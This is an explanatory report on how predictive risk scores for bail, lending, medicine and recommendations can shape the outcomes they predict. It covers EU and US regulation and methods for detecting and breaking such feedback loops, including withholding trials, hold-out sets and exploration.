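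The Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't specifically require the logs to record what later happened to the person who was scored. If the logs included the score, the decision and the later outcome, researchers could use them to study a tool's effects.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The new dates are:

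| Rule or system | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on some individual crime prediction | Since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for new systems in areas such as education, employment, policing and courts | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for new AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
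| Other high-risk systems released before the duties start | Only if their design changes significantly |

The feedback-loop rule is among the postponed duties, so no developer has to comply with it yet. It might never apply to a private lender's existing model if the model's design stays the same. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on newer records would count as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, an old model could be repeatedly retrained on outcomes it has influenced without the rule ever applying.

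Guidance on how developers should monitor high-risk systems after release is also missing. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and could use it to recommend comparing outcomes with and without a tool.

*Article 86* of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly harms them. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. A defendant could therefore ask how the score affected his sentence, which is part of what Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want, but he would have no clear right to know how the sentence might affect his risk of reoffending.

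This right has formally applied since August 2026, according to the application dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

### The ban on some crime prediction

The AI Act already bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The reason is that the law should judge people by what they have done, not by what a system predicts they will do. That reason would apply whether or not the prediction influenced anyone's behaviour.

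The word "solely" keeps many tools outside the ban. The ban doesn't apply when AI supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A judge sentencing someone after a conviction will usually have such facts, so a tool like the one that scored Terrell could probably remain legal, though it would be classified as high-risk. Forecasts about places are also outside the ban if they don't profile individuals, so the ban wouldn't stop police from using software like PredPol's.

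A year after the ban took effect, no regulator had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions, according to another post in the Forum's *Red Lines* series.

Older rules and ordinary oversight can still have an effect. The Forum reports that the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, a reoffending score that the service had used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation had found that OxRec relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. But checking for misjudged risks can miss self-fulfilling predictions, because they look correct.

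### Recommenders and American courts

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing an algorithm's effects on people. According to the European Commission's guidelines, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their services, such as harm to elections and public debate. They must also consider how their recommender systems influence those risks.

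This duty, which already applies, is to consider a recommender's influence rather than its accuracy. It doesn't specify an experiment, so a company might rely on expert opinion or statistics about what users see. A natural alternative would be an experiment like the one on X, which tested whether hostile posts made users colder towards the other party.

The risks a platform must assess also differ from the outcomes its recommender predicts. A video site could study its effect on elections without measuring how much its ranking increases clicks. Performative power would be one way to measure this increase. The European Union's 2026 amendments make the largest platforms' risk assessments and audits the starting point for checking AI systems built into those platforms, so the quality of the assessments will matter for both laws.

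Among the cases discussed so far, the closest US rule comes from the Loomis decision, which applies only in Wisconsin. Judges there must give reasons for a sentence that are independent of the risk score, but nobody has to check whether a lower score would have changed the sentence.

The Wisconsin court also required a warning to judges that developers must keep monitoring risk assessment tools and adjusting them as the population changes. This is sensible if the changes have nothing to do with the scores. But if the scores have changed who reoffends, adjusting the tool to match the new figures would make it look accurate again without undoing its effect on reoffending.

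## How can a feedback loop be detected and broken?

The most reliable way to detect a prediction's influence is to withhold it in some randomly chosen cases and compare the outcomes. To break a loop, engineers usually need data that earlier predictions haven't influenced, or separate forecasts for each possible decision. The drawback of these methods is that some people must go without a prediction or receive one that is partly random. Sometimes it is better to change how people respond to a high score, or not to predict at all.

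### Withholding the score

In a withholding trial, researchers randomly choose whether the person handling a case, such as a judge, sees the score. If judges decide differently when they see it, the score influences decisions, and if defendants then behave differently too, it also influences outcomes. The tool should still score the cases where the judge doesn't see the score, so that researchers can examine high and low scorers separately.

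Researchers used this design to study bail decisions in Dane County and Utah. Imai and colleagues point out that the Utah judges worked from paper files, so defendants couldn't tell whether the judge had seen a score. The score could therefore affect defendants only through the judge's decision. But in a school, a student who hears that she is likely to drop out may become discouraged whatever her teachers do, and a trial would measure that effect together with the effect of her teachers' response to the score.

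A withholding trial doesn't show whether the influenced outcomes change later predictions. To test that, engineers can train one model on the cases with scores and another on the cases without, then check whether the two models score the same people differently.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method for determining whether a model caused a change in the data. It requires deliberately giving some cases the wrong prediction, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for cancer diagnoses. Just watching for changes in the data is easier, but it doesn't show whether the model caused them, because populations also change for other reasons.

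### Judges who see only some of the scores

Most experiments assume that showing a judge the score in one case doesn't affect her decisions in other cases. Raji and Liu, in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways this assumption could fail. A judge who rarely sees scores may ignore them because she wants to treat all her cases consistently. A judge who sees many high-risk warnings may run out of capacity to act on them. A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may stop trusting it.

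Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge who sees scores in half of her cases follows 40% of the recommendations she would otherwise have rejected, while a judge who sees them in every case follows 60%. If following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points, a trial that shows scores in half of the cases will find a rise of 4 points, but adopting the tool for every case will produce a rise of 6. If more frequent warnings instead lead judges to follow fewer of them, the trial will overestimate the effect.

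In the Dane County trial, a single judge saw scores only in even-numbered cases. The researchers found no significant spillovers between cases. But Raji and Liu argue that their test couldn't detect spillovers that depend on the overall share of cases in which the judge saw a score. The test checked whether the order of cases mattered, and reordering them doesn't change that share.

Their remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges see scores in every case and others in none. In simulations based on the Dane County data, the choice of design changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Because the simulations assumed that judges behave in the ways described, they show only that spillovers could matter a great deal. A reliable trial that randomised judges would need many courts, because some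 judges are much harsher than others and a county has far fewer judges than cases.

### Keeping a group without predictions

Each time an organisation retrains its model, it needs data that the existing model's scores have not influenced. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before each update, a hospital choose some patients at random and treat them without calculating a score. Engineers would then train the new model only on this group, called a hold-out set.

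Their main example is ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin can lower the risk, but it has slight risks of its own, so doctors don't prescribe it to everyone. If engineers retrain the model on all patients, the traits that led doctors to prescribe aspirin will look safer than they are, and the new model may miss women who need it. Women in the hold-out set receive the care that doctors would give without the score, so their records don't have this problem.

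Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute for a hold-out set. Doctors leave many of them untreated because their risk seems low, so the group isn't typical.

Retraining until the score stabilizes also isn't enough. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk of a blood clot without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat patients more intensively when the score is higher. The score could settle at 30%, because doctors would respond to that score with mild treatment, which would lower the risk to 30%. The score would then be accurate, but the patient would get less treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

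A hold-out set that is too small makes the new model inaccurate for everyone, while one that is too large leaves too many people without a score. Suppose a health service has 100,000 patients, and going without a score raises a patient's risk of illness by 1 percentage point. For everyone else, the errors of a model trained on *n* patients raise the risk by 10/*n* points. The table shows the results for these invented numbers.

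| Size of hold-out set | Extra illnesses in the set | Extra illnesses among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 101 |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, the total cost of a well-designed hold-out set grows only in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the population size. If the population is a thousand times larger, the total cost is about a hundred times larger, so the cost per person falls by nine-tenths. If engineers retrain the model on records its predictions have influenced, or never retrain it, the errors don't shrink as the population grows. Hold-out sets are therefore better suited to a national health service than to a small clinic.

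A hold-out set measures people's risk under ordinary care, not their risk if untreated. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia example, patients with asthma had a low risk of death because hospitals already treated them intensively, so a hold-out set would not have corrected the misleading forecast. Spillovers can occur here too, because doctors may apply what they learn from scored patients to patients without scores.

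### Is it fair to withhold a score?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to use a hold-out set, because the alternatives make predictions worse for the whole population. In the table above, a hold-out set of 1,000 people causes 10 extra illnesses among its members but prevents many more among everyone else. A patient in the set could still fairly object that she bears a risk for other people's benefit.

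*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2025) assesses the practice by four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people justly. It also discusses informed consent, telling patients the truth, and equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better).

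Equipoise is probably the hardest of these to satisfy. Doctors can justify an ordinary trial because nobody yet knows whether the treatment works, and they can stop once they find out. With a hold-out set, a hospital would withhold a score from some patients even though it already believes the score helps, and it would have to keep doing so for as long as it updated the model. Choosing people at random and keeping each person's time in the set short would spread the burden more fairly. Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would make the data less representative.

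The objection is weaker when a high score leads to punishment. A defendant like Terrell would have been better off in the hold-out set. If nobody knows whether a court's scores do more good than harm, withholding some of them is as defensible as using them.

### Predicting from predictions

A lender that is unwilling to leave any applicant without a score can still record every score it uses. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest using these records to train a second model, which takes as inputs the facts about each person and the first model's prediction. They call this "predicting from predictions". If it works, the lender can estimate how borrowers would respond to a new scoring model before deploying it.

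Feedback loops are hard to detect because a model normally gives the same score to everyone with the same facts. Suppose that for each payment an applicant has missed, a lender's score rises by 10 points and the default rate rises by 6 percentage points. Missed payments may be a sign of financial trouble, and the score may have no effect. Or each missed payment may add only 1 percentage point to the risk, and each point of the score may add another half a percentage point by raising the interest rate. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, because 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

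Suppose the lender wants to switch to a model that adds only 5 points to the score for each missed payment. The default rate will still rise by 6 percentage points per missed payment if the score has no effect on defaults, but by only 3.5 if the score affects defaults through interest rates. The lender can't tell which is right by collecting more records of the same kind, because no two borrowers with the same history ever had different scores.

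A lender can test whether its risk scores affect defaults by adding a small random amount to each score. Borrowers with the same history then get different scores, so the lender can see whether those with higher scores default more. But the results apply only to scores that those borrowers had some chance of receiving, so the lender learns little about a very different model from small random changes.

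If the model sorts people into categories, such as high and low risk, the lender doesn't need to add randomness. It can compare people just above and below a cutoff, as researchers did in Virginia and Wisconsin. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, it would have to assume that the label affects everyone by the same amount.

Researchers can still detect the influence of a model that gives continuous scores with no randomness, if they make strong assumptions. For instance, suppose they know that the default rate would rise in a straight line with missed payments without the scores, and that the scores rise in a curve. Any curve in the default rate must then come from the scores. But researchers rarely know the shape of such a relationship in advance.

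Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on census data with simulated reactions to predictions added. When there was no way to separate the two influences, including the old prediction as an input made the second model worse at forecasting what would happen under a new prediction. Categories, random scores or a suitable difference in shape each fixed this. They recommend using the method to guide small changes to a model, because forecasts about larger changes depend more heavily on the assumptions.

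Recording predictions takes little effort, but randomising them means that some people pay more for a loan by chance. Lenders in South Africa and Mexico took part in experiments that assigned interest rates at random, so the researchers' claim that regulation prevents this doesn't hold everywhere.

### Forecasting the result of each decision

A withholding trial can show that a score changes outcomes, but a judge also needs to know how each decision would affect the defendant in front of her. Imai and colleagues propose a triage score to help with this, which sorts defendants into the four types described earlier. "Safe" defendants would not be arrested again under either decision, "preventable" ones would be arrested again only if released without cash bail, "backlash" ones only if the judge set cash bail, and "hopeless" ones under both decisions.

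An ordinary bail score estimates only the risk of arrest after release, so it can't distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, or safe defendants from backlash ones. The table shows the chance of each type for two invented defendants.

| | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 50% |
| Preventable | 30% | 0% |
| Backlash | 0% | 10% |
| Hopeless | 10% | 40% |
| Risk of arrest if released | 40% | 40% |
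| Risk of arrest with cash bail | 10% | 50% |

Both defendants would get the same risk score, 40%, which is their chance of being arrested again if released. Cash bail would lower that chance to 10% for A and raise it to 50% for B. Suppose a new arrest counts as a harm of 1 and cash bail itself as a harm of 0.2. Releasing either defendant has an expected harm of 0.4. With cash bail, the expected harm is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for A and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for B, so cash bail is the better choice for A and release is better for B.

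As with prison sentences, even a perfect trial couldn't determine the chances of each type. Defendant A's two risks would be the same if 55% of people like him were safe, 35% preventable, 5% backlash and 5% hopeless. Imai and colleagues restrict how the judge values outcomes so that only the two risks matter. The judge can score a decision on what happened and on what would have happened otherwise, but not on the combination of the two. This rules out an extra penalty for decisions that turn someone who would have stayed out of trouble into an offender.

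They acknowledge that when the decision and the outcome are both yes-or-no, weighing the drawbacks of each decision in the ordinary way could give the same answers. In this simplest case, forecasting the risk under each decision is enough, and the four types mainly help to explain why. The method adds more when judges have several options, such as low bail, high bail and detention.

The estimates also assume that researchers know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the chance of a new arrest. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers had the paper files the judges saw, including the arresting officers' accounts. It would be hard to defend in a court where the judge meets the defendant. Judges must also have sometimes made different decisions about similar people, so that researchers can compare the outcomes.

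Imai and colleagues used this approach to evaluate decisions in the Utah trial, not to build a score for judges. Whether judges did better with the Public Safety Assessment depended on how much weight the researchers gave to each kind of harm. The more harmful they considered cash bail, the more often decisions made with the tool were better, which fits the finding that judges were harsher without it. Giving some weight to regret over unnecessary bail also favoured the tool, up to a point. In one version, the best simple rule led to much less cash bail once the researchers counted missed court dates after cash bail as a harm, which an ordinary risk score leaves out. Courts would have to choose these weights themselves, because data can't determine how bad it is to detain someone unnecessarily.

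Even a good conditional forecast can become outdated. If a court set cash bail for everyone like A, it would stop learning what happens when such people go free.

### Exploration and correction for position

Recommendation systems can keep learning about alternatives by sometimes arranging items at random, which engineers call exploration. On the invented site described earlier, 40% of visitors click whichever video is on top, and the rest compare the two videos, with 60% of them preferring B. If the site puts each video on top half of the time, A gets 44% of clicks and B gets 56%, so its operators can tell that B is more popular.

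Most sites would want to explore less than that. Suppose the site puts B on top in a random 50 of every 1,000 visits and A on top in the rest. A then gets 620 clicks and B gets 380, which makes A look better. To correct for position, the site divides the clicks in each arrangement by the chance of that arrangement:

- A: 608/0.95 + 12/0.05 = 880
- B: 342/0.95 + 38/0.05 = 1,120

B again has 56% of the total. The site can do this only if it has recorded how likely each arrangement was. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that earlier researchers also emphasised keeping such records. The result is less precise than it would be if both arrangements had the same number of visits, because a click in the rare arrangement counts 19 times as much as a click in the common one.

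A site could also use an existing measurement of how much position affects clicks. Based on the browser-extension experiment, a click on Google's preferred result in second place would count as about 1.8 clicks in first place. This avoids further randomisation but assumes that position affects every item equally.

Exploration gives some users worse results, as in the experiment on Bing. It also shows only what people would click now. If years of recommendations have changed someone's tastes, random recommendations will measure the new tastes, not the ones she would have had otherwise.

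### Changing people makes it harder to learn about them

Rodemann and colleagues show that an organisation faces a trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them. They illustrate it with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one recorded fact had changed for 1,816 of them, or about 3%. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model's predictions and calculated how much worse a retrained model might do on the whole population than on this sample. With 95% confidence, the difference in error was at most 0.30. For comparison, guessing 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.69. Of the 0.30, only 0.01 came from the limited sample size, and the other 0.29 came from the 3% of people whose records had changed.

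One simulation assigned job training to between 1% and 50% of people, starting with those at the highest predicted risk, and assumed the training always worked. The more people the agency helped, the weaker the guarantee became. The guarantee is a worst-case limit, so the real errors could be much smaller. The records also didn't include any actual predictions, which agencies seldom keep. An employment agency exists to get people into work, so it shouldn't help fewer of them just to keep its data clean.

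They advise keeping the first model, which the engineers trained before any predictions had influenced the data, and using later data to estimate how many people react to them. This makes sense if people change mainly because of the predictions. If the population is also changing for other reasons, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues expect among pregnant women, the first model will become outdated and the hospital will need a hold-out set.

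### Choosing safeguards

Few organisations could afford to use all of these methods. *When Predictions Shape Reality* offers a way to choose, which rates a system as low, medium or high for how strongly its predictions change the data (strength) and for how serious the consequences of that influence are (impact). Seven of the nine combinations fall into three zones:

- If strength is low and impact is low or medium, as with forecasts of demand in a shop, ordinary monitoring and retraining are enough.
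- If strength is medium or high but impact is low, as with music recommendations, engineers can rely on automatic methods that account for people's reactions.
- If impact is high, as with bail and credit scores, people should review and redesign the system instead of automatically retraining it.

The zones don't cover systems with medium impact and medium or high strength, such as shopping recommendations and taxi fares that rise with demand, but the paper suggests automatic methods for those too.

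The impact rating counts only the harm or benefit that comes from a prediction's influence on the outcome it predicts. An accurate hurricane forecast may save many lives, but its impact rating is low because it doesn't change the hurricane.

The matrix is a useful reminder that automatic retraining is riskier for bail than for music. But it can't replace measurement, because an organisation has to know how strong a prediction's influence is before rating it. The paper rates the influence of credit scoring as high, but in the Mexican credit card experiment interest rates had only a small effect on default, which would suggest a lower rating for that lender. The paper rates bail scores as medium because a judge makes the final decision, but judges in different places responded to the same tool in different ways. The paper acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

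### Changing the response, or not predicting

Better data can't fix a loop if the usual response to a high score is harmful. A court that wants people to come to their hearings could respond to a high score with supervision or practical support instead of cash bail. A lender could test whether offering risky borrowers smaller loans leads to fewer defaults than charging them more. A hospital could require a minimum period of treatment before doctors act on a poor prognosis. That would reveal some mistaken predictions, although it would prolong treatment for patients who can't recover.

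Sometimes the organisation has no helpful way to respond, or can choose a response without individual predictions. Memphis, for example, had no money to act on its model's predictions about properties. Wisconsin could have sent extra help to the few high schools with the most dropouts, without scoring any students.

A forecast can also do harm simply because people read it. In the invented bank-run example, the newspaper could publish a forecast that keeps readers calm or one that starts a panic, and both would be equally accurate. It could instead report what it knows about the bank's finances without giving a probability. Readers might still panic, but they would be reacting to facts about the bank rather than to a forecast of each other's behaviour.
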